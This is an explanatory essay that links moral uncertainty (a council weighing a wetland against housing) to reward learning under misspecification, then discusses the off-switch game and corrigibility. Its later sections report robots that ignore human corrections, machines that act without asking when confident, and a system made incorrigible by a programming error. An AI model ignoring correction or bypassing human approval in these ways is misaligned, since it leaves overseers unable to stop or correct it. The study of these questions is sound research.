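The unease about the wetland seems to be good evidence for Theory 3, but the council had it long before the theory. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that this is a problem for Bayesians, because updating on evidence a person is already certain of changes nothing. Yet old evidence can seem to support a new theory. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein explained it with general relativity, and the explanation seemed to support his theory.

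One remedy is to ask how credible the theory would be to someone who lacked the evidence, and then update on that evidence. The earlier calculation that raised the credence in Theory 3 from 1 percent to about 17 percent worked this way.

A theory devised to fit an intuition will always do well on this test. Others could have devised theories on which it is wrong to destroy the snails' habitat, or to interfere with natural processes, and these would fit the unease equally well. If five such theories are equally credible and start with a combined credence of 1 percent, the unease raises their total to 17 percent, or about 3.4 percent each. This division hardly matters for the wetland decision, because all five theories count against building, but it does matter for choices on which they disagree, such as whether to move the snails to another pond.

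Theory 3 can gain a larger share of credence by fitting judgments that nobody had in mind when devising it. For example, it might explain why killing the last hundred animals of a rare species seems worse than killing a hundred animals of a common one. If the council shares that judgment and the other four theories don't account for it, credence shifts from them to Theory 3.

### Paying to find out sooner

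Nobody can plan for a particular theory before hearing of it, but the council can decide how much effort to spend looking for new theories. MacAskill and colleagues calculate the value of moral information with the same method used to value the council's letter at 2 points.

They apply it to a foundation that has $10 million to give away. It could buy bed nets that protect people from malaria, which would provide 100,000 extra years of healthy life, or fund campaigns that get hens out of cages. Its leader has 99 percent credence that getting hens out of cages does no good, and 1 percent credence that a year outside a cage is worth a hundredth of a healthy year for a human. The campaigns have an expected value of 38,000 healthy years, so she should choose the nets. But if the improbable view is true, the campaigns are worth 3.8 million healthy years, 3.7 million more than the nets. Learning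 which view is true has a 1 percent chance of gaining her that difference, so it is worth 37,000 healthy years, or $3.7 million at the nets' price of $100 per healthy year.

Real inquiry is less reliable. She might read what philosophers have written about animals and see which side has the better arguments. The value of doing so falls quickly as her trust in those arguments falls:

| Chance that the better arguments favor the truth | Value of finding out which side they favor |
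|---|---|
| 100% | $3.7 million |
| 90% | $2.3 million |
| 75% | $0.3 million |
| 70% | Nothing |

At 70 percent, the reading is worthless to her because even a clear win for the hens would leave the nets ahead.

This calculation needs a list of the things she might learn. MacAskill and colleagues suggest estimating how likely inquiry is to change someone's view by looking at how often it has done so before, and how much difference it made. This also works for missing theories, because nobody has to describe them. If a year of consultation has turned up an overlooked view in one in ten land decisions, and finding it improved the choice by 20 points on average, another year is worth about 2 points, minus any loss from the delay.

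*The Value of Normative Information* (Russell 2021) shows that MEC, applied in the usual way, can recommend against learning which theory is true even when the answer is free. In its example, Rita doesn't know whether it is rational to be averse to risk. She can keep a sticker worth 32 or gamble it on a coin toss for a mug worth 96. The gamble scores 48 on a risk-neutral theory and 24 on a risk-averse one. She could also ask an oracle which theory is correct and then do what it recommends. Asking scores 40 on the first theory and 22 on the second. If she thinks the two theories equally likely, the averages are 36 for gambling, 32 for keeping the sticker and 31 for asking.

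The same problem arises with the letter that would tell the council whether Theory 1 or Theory 2 is true. On Theory 1, reading it scores 6, because there is a 40 percent chance that it would lead the council not to build. On Theory 2, reading it scores 2, so the average is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4, compared with 6 for building without reading it.

This is absurd because it counts the value Theory 1 assigns to what the council would do if Theory 1 were false. Russell proposes using each theory to score an option only in cases where that theory is true, much as Podgorski does for Heloise and her box. Asking the oracle then averages 40, more than gambling, and reading the letter still scores 8.

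Russell also finds that if a rule always favors learning normative truths, it will sometimes recommend against learning ordinary facts. The council avoids this conflict because its theories treat risk the same way and differ only in what they value. Its decision is then an ordinary expected-utility problem with the facts and the true theory as the unknowns, and I. J. Good proved that free information never makes such a decision worse in expectation. A council that was also unsure whether to be cautious would not have this guarantee.

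### Keeping the choice open

The council can also use its expectations about what it will discover. Steele and Stefánsson's principle of Awareness Reflection, that present credences should match expected later ones, requires it to do so. They defend the principle by arguing that a bookmaker could sell anyone who breaks it a series of bets that each look fair to her but together guarantee a loss. Steele and Stefánsson (2022) extend the idea to values in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*. A woman who can't imagine what parenthood would be like should ask how someone just like her, but more aware, would judge it, and average over the answers she thinks possible.

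Suppose the council thinks there is a 20 percent chance that another year of discussion will turn up a theory like Theory 3, to which it would give a credence of 0.25. Otherwise its credences will stay at 0.6 in Theory 1 and 0.4 in Theory 2. Its expected credences are 0.57 in Theory 1, 0.38 in Theory 2 and 0.05 in the new theory, and it should adopt these now. With these credences, building has the higher expected choiceworthiness, by 5.7 − 1.9 − 1.5 = 2.3. This method gives the council a credence and a value for the part of the catch-all that it might discover within a year, but not for theories it will never find.

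Building now has a lead of 2.3 over never building, but the council could also wait a year and then decide. Suppose the delay makes the houses worth 9 instead of 10 on Theory 1 and changes nothing else.

| | No new theory (80%) | New theory (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 6 | −3 | 4.2 |
| Wait, then choose | 5.4 (build) | 1.5 (leave) | 4.62 |
| Never build | 2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

Waiting is best, although the council will probably end up building. If it had to commit now to building next year, the average would be only 3.63, so the freedom to change its mind is worth about 1 point. With these stakes, waiting is better than building now if the chance of finding such a theory is above about 12 percent.

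Waiting has extra value because the council can still build later but can't bring back the snails after building. If it could restore the wetland cheaply, it should build at once and reverse the decision if it learned of Theory 3.

One objection to keeping options open is that this has unforeseen effects too. While the council waits, families may leave the town for good, or a farm upstream may drain the wetland anyway. An undiscovered theory may also imply that it is seriously wrong to make people wait for homes while a council reflects. Waiting has an advantage of only 0.42 in the table, so a 5 percent chance that the delay will do an unforeseen 10 points of harm would reduce its expected choiceworthiness by 0.5 and reverse the result. The council can limit some of these losses by ending the delay early if it notices something going wrong. But an option looks reversible when its *known*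 effects are reversible, and the unknown effects of waiting are as hard for the council to estimate as those of building.

If waiting led by more, the choice would depend less on such guesses. With a 40 percent chance of finding a new theory, building now would average 2.4 and waiting 3.84, so an expected loss of half a point wouldn't change which is better. The case for waiting is therefore strongest in areas where people have recently been changing their minds, since that is evidence that they will do so again.

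The council might instead protect the wetland with a covenant that permanently forbids building. This would save the snails but prevent later councils from acting on theories that favor houses. Steele and Stefánsson think that paying to stop one's more aware self from acting looks irrational, provided that only awareness will change. They contrast this with a father who has a vasectomy while he still remembers the sleepless nights, because he expects to forget what they were like. A later council may know of more theories but also be under pressure from a developer. The present council could require a year of public hearings before anyone builds, which would make it harder for the developer to rush a decision through and would leave later councils free to use what they had learned.

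## What happens when a reward learner cannot represent the true reward?

Engineers run into a problem like the council's when they build a system that has to work out what a person wants. A reward function specifies numerically what an AI system should pursue, and few people could write a good one by hand. Someone who programs a robot arm to bring cups to the table quickly may forget to mention the laptop in its path or the coffee that might spill. Reward learning avoids this by letting people demonstrate a task, correct the system while it works, or pick the better of two results. The system then looks for the reward function that best explains what they did.

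Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behavior that earns a lot of it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an argument by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell that a reward function is often a much more compact description of behavior than a rule for every situation. A learned reward can also carry over to new places, so engineers have used learned rewards to steer self-driving cars in surroundings where nobody had given a demonstration. Chatbot developers instead ask people to pick the better of two answers, then fit a reward model to those choices.

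### From choices to a reward function

A reward learner needs a hypothesis space, which is the set of reward functions it is able to consider. In robotics, designers often build one from features, which are measurable aspects of a task, such as the cup's distance from the laptop. Each candidate reward function gives the features different weights:

R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + θ₃φ₃

Here φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ are the values of three features for a given movement, and θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are their weights, which the robot has to learn. If no feature measures how full the cup is, no weights can make the reward depend on it.

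The learner also needs a model of how people choose. People make mistakes, so the standard model assumes only that they choose better options more often. The probability that a person chooses option *c* is

P(*c*) = exp(β × R(*c*)) / Σ exp(β × R(*c*′))

where the sum runs over all the options she had. The confidence parameter, β, sets how reliably her choices follow her wants. If one of two options is better by 1 point, she chooses it 50 percent of the time when β is 0, 73 percent when β is 1, and more than 99 percent when β is 5. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as the standard basis for chatbot reward models.

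The robot can then apply Bayes's rule. Suppose β is 1 and the robot can carry a cup along a low path or a high one. One possible reward function favors keeping the cup near the table, which makes the low path better by 1. The other favors keeping the cup away from the laptop, which makes the high path better by 1. If the two start out equally probable and the person chooses the high path three times, the odds are about 20 to 1 that she wants to protect the laptop.

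She would have made the same choices if she wanted hot coffee kept away from her own body and the high path was farther from her. None of the robot's reward functions represents that preference, and Bayes's rule only moves probability among the functions it has, so the robot becomes 95 percent sure that the laptop explains her choices. This is misspecification, in which the truth lies outside the hypothesis space or the learner's model of its evidence is wrong.

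### Near certainty in something false

A reward learner that cannot represent the true reward can still become confident in a wrong one. When the truth is among a learner's hypotheses, its belief converges on the truth in the long run. Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that when the truth is not among them, belief ends up, under certain conditions, inside a limited set of hypotheses. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) explains that these are the hypotheses closest to the truth, and that in many ordinary cases there is only one.

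"Closest" has an exact meaning here. If *p* gives the true probabilities and *h* the ones a hypothesis predicts, the distance between them is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(*p*, *h*) = Σ *p*(*x*) × ln [*p*(*x*) / *h*(*x*)]

Suppose the person wants full cups carried low, so that they don't spill from a height, and empty cups carried high, out of her way. Half the cups are full, so she chooses the low path half the time. The robot has no feature for fullness and considers two reward functions. Under the speed reward, the low path is slightly better because it is shorter, and the model predicts she will choose it 60 percent of the time. Under the table reward, closeness to the table matters a lot, and the model predicts 90 percent.

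Each time she chooses the low path, the odds of the speed reward against the table reward shrink by a factor of 0.6/0.9. Each time she chooses the high path, they grow by a factor of 0.4/0.1. After 20 trips, with ten of each choice, the logarithm of the odds is

10 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 10 × ln(0.4/0.1) = −4.1 + 13.9 = 9.8

If the robot started with even odds between the speed reward and the table reward, the odds are now about 18,000 to 1 in favor of speed. The robot is more than 99.99 percent sure that she cares about speed, which she doesn't. The log-odds grow by 0.49 on an average trip because the speed reward is at a distance of 0.02 from the truth and the table reward is at 0.51.

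The robot reaches this false certainty long before its data could show that anything is wrong. Someone with a 60 percent chance of choosing the low path on each trip would choose it ten times or fewer in 20 trips about one time in four, so ten low choices are unremarkable. The chance of 100 or fewer low choices in 200 trips is only about 1 in 400, so 100 should raise suspicion. Even then, Bayes's rule would not reveal the misfit, because it compares the hypotheses only with one another.

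The mistake does more harm when the robot moves to a new place. In this kitchen the low path is the shortest, but in another the shortest path may pass over a laptop. A robot that is sure the person cares about speed would take it.

Berk also found that belief need not settle. If the two hypotheses had predicted 40 and 60 percent, they would have been equally far from the truth, and each choice would have moved the log-odds by 0.4 toward one or the other. After 100 trips, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that the odds favored one hypothesis by at least 50 to 1. The favored hypothesis would keep changing as the trips went on.

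More evidence of the same kind does not fix a learner's inability to represent the true reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes an expert whose behavior fits a reward function close but not identical to the true one. More demonstrations reduce the learner's estimation error but not the gap between the two reward functions: "No amount of demonstrations removes this bias." A much larger hypothesis space is not enough by itself either. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) shows that even when a model has infinitely many dimensions, all of the probability stays inside it if the truth is some distance outside the model.

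A robot's actions also affect the evidence it learns from, because people respond to them. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends Berk's result to learners that affect their own evidence. Their beliefs stay near the hypotheses that best fit the evidence their actions have produced, so the best-fitting hypotheses can change as their behavior does.

### A push that teaches the wrong lesson

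*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studied this problem with a robot arm that carried a cup while people corrected it by pushing. Existing methods treated every push as evidence about the weights of the robot's features. Suppose a person pushes the arm away because it is too close to her, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. The push also moves the cup closer to the table, and the robot has a feature for that distance, so it learns to carry cups closer to the table.

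Their remedy relies on the assumption that people don't waste effort. If the person had wanted the cup lower, she would have pushed it straight down. After each push, the robot finds the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and estimates its confidence as

β = *k* / [2 × (‖*u*‖² − ‖*u*\*‖²)]

where ‖*u*‖² is the squared size of the actual push, ‖*u*\*‖² is that of the gentlest one, and *k* is the number of joints the push can act on, which is 7 for this arm. If the squared sizes are 10 and 9, β is 3.5. If they are 10 and 1, most of her effort did nothing to the known features, and β is about 0.4. The robot converts β into a probability that she was correcting something it knows about, and scales its learning accordingly. If that probability is close to 1, it changes its weights as the older methods did. If it is close to 0, it leaves them alone.

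To find out which values of β to expect, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push a robot arm that wasn't learning. The people tried to change the cup's height above the table, its distance from them, or its angle. The researchers then calculated what β would have been if the robot had known only some of these features. β was significantly higher when people were trying to change a feature the robot knew. Pushes meant to change other features still noticeably changed the known ones, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things people didn't mean to teach it.

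Another 12 people then corrected a robot that did learn. In two tasks it carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in one task of each pair and lacked it in the other. Each participant tried both the ordinary method and the cautious one, without being told how either worked. The two methods performed equally well when the robot had the feature, but when it lacked the feature, the cautious method kept its movements significantly closer to the desired ones.

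Participants reported less unintended learning with the cautious method, but they did not rate it significantly better at doing the task as they wanted or at understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because a robot with no feature for the cup's angle can't learn to hold the cup upright, however carefully it treats the evidence. The study was small, and its participants were all aged 18 to 30 and from one campus, so it is better evidence that the method can work than of how much it would help in ordinary homes.

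### Estimating confidence from demonstrations

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues 2020) extended the idea to full demonstrations. The robot gives a probability to every combination of a reward function and a value of β, which was previously fixed, and updates these probabilities by Bayes's rule.

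In the example of the full and empty cups, suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to β being 0 or 1. If β is 0, both reward functions predict that the person will choose the low path half the time, as she does.

| | Odds of speed against table after 20 trips | After 200 trips |
|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 1 | 18,000 to 1 | More than 10⁴² to 1 |
| β either 0 or 1 | 1.7 to 1 | 1.02 to 1 |

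The probability that β is 0 rises to 75 percent after 20 trips and 99 percent after 200. Her choices then provide almost no evidence about which reward function is correct, because both functions predict the same choices when β is 0. The robot has avoided a serious error, but it now treats her as choosing at random, although she follows a simple rule without mistakes.

The robot also carries every cup low, as it would if it were certain about speed, because both of its reward functions favor the low path. It is still wrong about half the cups. The robot can infer from its estimate of β that its reward functions explain her choices badly, but not how either path would score on the reward function it lacks.

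Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a third group of 12 people, who guided the arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot knew about three features, which were efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. It considered 19 ways of weighting them and nine values of β. The participants' instructions and the starting position varied:

| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What it inferred |
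|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | The right reward, with high confidence, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their bodies | No | No clear reward, with the lowest confidence |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | From some demonstrations, that they were avoiding the laptop, with high confidence |
| Keep the cup near the table | Yes | No clear reward from one demonstration, the right one from all 12 |

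In the third case, some of the paths that kept the cup away from people also kept it away from the laptop, so one of the robot's reward functions explained them well. Other participants took the shortest path that avoided their bodies, which passed near the laptop, and the robot's confidence was low for those paths. The robot can therefore fail to detect that a feature is missing from its list when that feature is correlated with a listed one. More varied demonstrations make this less likely.

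The last case shows the opposite error. People lowered the cup gradually, but the robot's formula favored bringing it down to the table at once, so a single sensible demonstration looked like a mistake. More generally, Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can't tell from low confidence whether its list of features is incomplete or its model of how people choose is wrong.

They say the method "does not allow the robot to magically learn the correct behavior", but they suggest several things a robot could do when its confidence is low. If it is collaborating with a person, it could stop and ask what she meant. If it is only working near her, it could ignore the correction and carry on. It could also plan with the probabilities it has, giving more weight to the parts of the task it is surer about.

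Ignoring the correction is the most troubling of these responses. A robot that dismisses a push because it has no feature for distance from people will keep moving close to the person who pushed it. It may be better for the robot to yield without understanding why it was pushed, but we can't determine from the estimate of β when a system should defer to human correction.

### Wrong about what the person could have done

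A learner can also infer the wrong reward when the true reward function is in its hypothesis space. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye and she didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both packs infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The robot is wrong about which options she was choosing between, and the standard model's formula sums over those options.

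Freedman and colleagues simulated people who had to cross a grid containing lava, and compared several kinds of mistake a robot could make about those people's options. Most mistakes did little damage, and in at least half of the cases of each kind, the robot performed no worse than one that knew the real options. The researchers also proved that under certain symmetry conditions, the good and bad effects of such mistakes cancel out on average.

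The worst kind of mistake caused an average loss about nine times as large as the next worst kind. Suppose a person can choose only between two bad routes, both long and full of lava, and takes the slightly better one. If the robot thinks she could have taken several shorter routes with less lava, it infers that she wants long routes and lava, the opposite of the truth. Still, Freedman and colleagues say that assuming people have too many options tends to be safer than assuming they have too few. The easiest sign of a mistake to spot is a choice that the robot thought impossible, and they think the robot should then fall back on some safe default behavior.

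*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) reviews proofs that a learner generally can't infer both what people want and how they choose from their behavior alone. A person who always chooses the low path for a robot carrying cups might want them carried low, or might want them carried high and consistently choose badly. The paper also cites a 2023 result that, in some settings, arbitrarily small errors in the model of how people choose can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

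Sometimes a person would reject every reward function that produces the behavior she wants. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) imagine a supervisor who wants a robot to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches, but has mixed up which switch leads there. Any reward function that looks right to her sends the robot to the unsafe state. They propose that the robot try to infer which states she wants it to reach or avoid. This would help with the switches, where her goal is clear, but a robot still can't infer a wish about something that its description of the world leaves out.

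### When any behavior fits

Designers could replace the short list of features with a neural network that can represent an enormous range of reward functions, which makes the hypothesis space more likely to contain the true one. But Bobu and colleagues warn that misfit becomes harder to detect, because a large space will usually contain some reward function that explains any single demonstration. Designers then need many varied demonstrations to show that no function in the space explains them all.

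In the extreme case, there is no misfit to detect. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if a person takes every available action with nonzero probability, the standard model can reproduce her behavior with some reward function. For a single repeated choice, if β is 1 and the reward of each option is the logarithm of how often she chooses it, the formula returns exactly those frequencies. If the robot scored the low and high paths this way, it would fit her choices perfectly but give the paths equal rewards and wrongly conclude that she was indifferent between them.

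A flexible model could learn the right rule if its input showed how full the cup was. A camera image might show this, but no network could recover it from a list of joint positions. So a larger hypothesis space helps only if the input contains what the person cares about.

This is less of a problem for chatbot reward models, which read the whole text of an answer. But they usually assume that a single scoring function lies behind everyone's choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes two ways this assumption fails. People's preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of scores can represent that. Raters also disagree with one another. If half of them always prefer A and half always prefer B, the comparisons look the same as if everyone were indifferent. The paper cites a proof that pairwise comparisons can't identify such groups and that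 rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

A reward learner can detect cyclic preferences by checking its predictions against the comparisons. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so they predict an even split for every pair, and enough comparisons would show that this is wrong. When two equally large groups disagree about a pair, an even split is the correct prediction, so the same check finds no error.

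### Asking about the features on the list

Recent research has made robots better at identifying what they don't know about features they already represent. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) note that people can't attend to everything when they demonstrate a task. Someone focused on keeping a cup upright may let its distance from a laptop vary. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too focused on the cup to show that she does.

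Their robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If a feature hardly varies, the person was probably controlling it. If it varies a lot, the robot reports that it is unsure about that feature and requests more demonstrations. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations given after such an explanation improved the learned reward by only 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the explanation, further demonstrations made the learned reward slightly worse, even when people had watched the robot perform the task first. The explanation always named the right feature in this study.

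In a second paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu 2026), the robot asks people to choose between two movements that differ in the feature it is unsure about. It also discards what it had inferred about that feature from the careless demonstrations, as a cautious robot discards a push it can't explain. In simulations, this did 13 percent better than a standard method after five questions, and 30.8 percent better in the most favorable case. A study with 12 people also found an improvement. However, asking about one feature at a time doesn't show the robot how to balance that feature against the others. In some simulations, performance rose at first and then fell as the robot put too much weight on the feature it had asked about.

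Both methods assume that designers have supplied a list of candidate features, and they use a language model to remove the irrelevant ones. The robot in the cup example could therefore ask about speed and height, but not about fullness. A language model can also write the list. *FaST* (2025), a method for learning individuals' preferences from fewer than 100 questions, gives the whole questionnaire to GPT-4o and asks it to propose the features on which the possible answers differ. This is cheaper than hiring an expert and may well produce a longer list, but designers can't tell from the list which features the model missed.

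Even research on misspecification often assumes that the true reward is in the class of reward functions the learner considers. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) makes this assumption about the expert's reward, although it studies a learner that can't reproduce the expert's behavior.

### Teaching the robot a new feature

Other methods let people add features to the list. In Feature Expansive Reward Learning (Bobu et al., 2021), a person moves the robot arm from a place where the new feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to well away from it. After a few of these demonstrations, a neural network learns a feature whose value falls along each path.

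Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that moving the arm changes many things at once. If a cup stands next to the laptop, moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other. They propose keeping the robot's movement fixed and letting the person move the objects instead, so that if she moves only the laptop, only the laptop can explain the change.

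They tested this in simulation, using examples they made themselves. When the examples came from moving the arm, none of their models learned that the laptop mattered and the cup beside it didn't. When the examples came from moving the laptop, one of the models learned a feature close to the correct one.

Another of their tests resembles the problem of the full and empty cups. The robot had to avoid the laptop only when it was carrying an open cup. The 2021 method received no information about whether a cup was open, so it learned the same feature for open and closed cups. Two of the newer models received that information and made almost no errors with closed cups. But Ngui and colleagues had specified by hand that cups can be open or closed. Without that, the robot could not have learned the difference, however many times the person moved the laptop.

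Someone also has to notice that a feature is missing. A low estimate of β could prompt the robot to ask for a lesson of this kind, and once it had learned the feature, it could estimate its weight as it does for any other feature. Until then, its plans do not account for whatever the person was trying to correct.

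## How far does the parallel between the two problems hold?

A robot with no feature for distance from people and a council that has never heard of Theory 3 make the same kind of mistake. Each picks the best option by the standards it has, and the standard that matters isn't among them. Most parts of one problem have a counterpart in the other:

| Moral uncertainty | Reward learning |
|---|---|
| Moral theory | Reward function |
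| List of theories | Hypothesis space |
| Credence in a theory | Posterior (the probability of a reward function after the evidence so far) |
| Choiceworthiness of an option | Reward of an action |
| Intuitions and arguments | Demonstrations, corrections and comparisons |
| Missing theory | True reward outside the hypothesis space |
| Catch-all | A signal that none of the reward functions fits, such as a low β |

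### The same sum

A robot that is unsure of the reward, and can't learn any more about it, should choose the action with the highest expected reward:

ER(*a*) = Σ P(R) × R(*a*)

This is the formula for expected choiceworthiness with different names. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues point out in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that such a robot behaves exactly as if it had one reward function, the average of all its candidates. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman worked in the other direction, turning MEC into a reward for training an agent by adding up the theories' scores, weighted by credence.

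The formula for the tipping point is therefore the same in both problems. Suppose the robot's reward functions favor the low path by 1 on average, and the function it lacks, which requires keeping hot coffee away from the person's body, favors the high path by 9. The robot would take the high path if it gave the missing function a probability above 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. It gives that function zero probability, so it takes the low path however bad the burn would be.

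The last row of the table is the loosest match. Bobu and colleagues criticize ordinary reward learners for working out which hypothesis is right without considering whether any of them is. The catch-all and a low β both address this, but the catch-all is a hypothesis, so it can have a credence before any evidence arrives, whereas a low β is only a finding about evidence the robot already has.

### Evidence of a bad fit

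A reward function, combined with a model of how people choose, predicts how often a person will make each choice. With enough observations, a designer can discover that every candidate reward function is wrong. A moral theory by itself predicts nothing about what anyone will feel. Counting the council's unease as evidence against Theories 1 and 2 requires assuming that such feelings tend to track the moral truth, and philosophers disagree about how far they do. A defender of Theory 1 can dismiss the unease as sentimental, and observing more of it would not prove him wrong.

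Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) ran into this problem in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*. Their system applies MEC to the outputs of three language models, each representing a different moral theory. They didn't want to rely on everyday moral opinion alone, because it may be wrong. But with no obvious alternative, they tested the system by comparing its answers with everyday moral judgments and asking three doctoral students in philosophy whether the answers matched their own.

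The robot's evidence also depends on an assumption about how people's choices relate to what they want, since people sometimes choose badly. But a person can correct the robot if it misreads her, and she has special authority about what she wants, whereas nobody has that kind of authority about what is right.

This advantage shrinks if designers want the robot to do what is right rather than what its user wants. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that the gap between "is" and "ought" affects even systems that are uncertain about their goals, because it applies to their starting probabilities. Facts about how people behave don't settle which goals a system ought to take seriously. The paper also draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that some human values are incommensurable. If he was right, there is no true utility function for the system to find, so every hypothesis space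 would be misspecified and adding more reward functions wouldn't help.

### Who sets the units

The scale of a reward function is also easier to determine than the scale of a moral theory. If β is 1 and one option scores 1 point higher than another, the person will choose it 73 percent of the time. Multiplying the reward function by 4 raises that prediction to 98 percent, so a designer can tell from the person's choices which scale is right. Multiplying Theory 2's scores by 4 changes none of the theory's implications, but it does change what the council should do under MEC.

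The designer fixes the unit by choosing β, and the robot can then learn the weights from data. If she later adds a feature for distance from people, the robot can learn its weight in the same units by observing how much speed a person will give up for more distance.

Designers lose this advantage when they put moral theories into a machine. Szabo and colleagues describe a firefighting robot that has time to deal with only one of two rooms. One person lies unconscious in the right room. Four people live in the left room, with an even chance that they have already escaped. Under a utilitarian theory, choosing the left room scores −1 and choosing the right room scores −2. Under a duty-based theory, on which the robot must save the person it can see, the left room scores −10,000 and the right room scores −1,000.

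With credence 0.99 in the utilitarian theory, the totals are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right. If the designers had entered −10 and −1 for the duty-based theory, the totals would have been −1.09 and −1.99, and the robot would have gone left. Both pairs of duty-based values rank the rooms in the same order and have the same ratio, so the designers' choice of unit decides who gets help.

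### Letting a person stop the machine

The most important difference is that someone knows what the robot is missing, whereas a missing moral theory may be unknown to everyone. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the person who pushes its arm away knows that it is too close.

The off-switch game shows how much depends on this. A machine that aims to do what is best for a person is considering an action. It doesn't know the action's value to her, which may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for her to allow or stop it.

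In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) explains the game with an example by Stuart Russell, one of its inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering an expensive hotel for Alice. He thinks its value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, all equally likely. If he books it without asking, the expected value is 10. If he asks, she has a 60 percent chance of approving a hotel worth 30 on average, and otherwise she gets 0, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The gain of 8 comes from the bad bookings that Alice prevents.

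Let *G* be the chance that the action is good times its average benefit when good, and let *H* be the chance that it is harmful times its average harm when harmful. For the hotel, *G* is 18 and *H* is 0.4 × 20 = 8. Acting is worth *G* − *H*. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is worth *G*, so a machine that thinks the action could be good or bad does best by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the value of free information, which is also what made the council's letter worth having.

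The result needs a person whose decisions depend on whether the action is good for her. A car that is taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer him a big red off switch. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε, however much is at stake. Waiting is then worth (1 − ε) × *G* − ε × *H*, which is more than acting is worth only if

ε < *H* / (*G* + *H*)

For the hotel this limit is 8/26, or about 31 percent, so Rob should ask Alice even if she is rather unreliable. Neth shows that the limit can be very small. If Rob thinks the hotel's value is between −10 and 90, *G* is 40.5 and *H* is only 0.5, so the limit is about 1.2 percent. If Rob then thinks there is more than a 1.2 percent chance that Alice will mumble, lie, or deceive herself about what she likes, he should book without asking.

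### When the machine's goal is wrong

Suppose that the machine's list of reward functions lacks the true one, and that the action is good according to every function on the list. *H* is then zero, so a machine with the slightest doubt about the person will act without asking. The machine might still be very uncertain about how good the action is. If Rob thought the hotel's value was anywhere from 10 to 60, he would have a lot to learn from Alice, but no answer he considered possible would make asking worthwhile. The council's letter would lose its value in the same way if both listed theories favored building.

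Two papers from 2017 examined what happens when the machine's model is wrong. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that infers what a person wants from their orders, then decides whether to obey. They proved that if the robot's model is right and the person sometimes gives bad orders, the best such robot does better than one that always obeys. In simulations with ten features, they removed some features from the robot's model or added irrelevant ones.

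A robot with too many features obeyed more than it needed to, but it eventually did as well as possible. A robot with too few obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed, because a robot that lacks features can't make sense of some orders. Suppose it has two features, and its three possible actions score −1, 0 and 1 on both of them. Whatever weights the robot gives the features, one of the extreme actions is at least as good as the middle one. A person who cares about a third consideration may have an excellent reason to order the middle action, but the robot will never rate it above both of the others.

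Milli and colleagues also found a way for the robot to detect that it is missing features. It obeys the first ten orders and calculates, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it had ever heard. A robot with the right features nearly always would, because some set of weights explains almost any single order. If the robot often wouldn't have obeyed, it probably lacks features, so it goes on obeying. In their simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when they weren't.

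Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considered a programming mistake instead. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) In his example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth 2 or −50, depending on something only the person knows. The system assigns the two cases equal probability and treats the person's orders as evidence about which one is true. But there is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has made a sign error that leads the system to score the risky action at 2 or 54. The risky action then scores higher than the safe one in both cases, so no order can change the system's choice.

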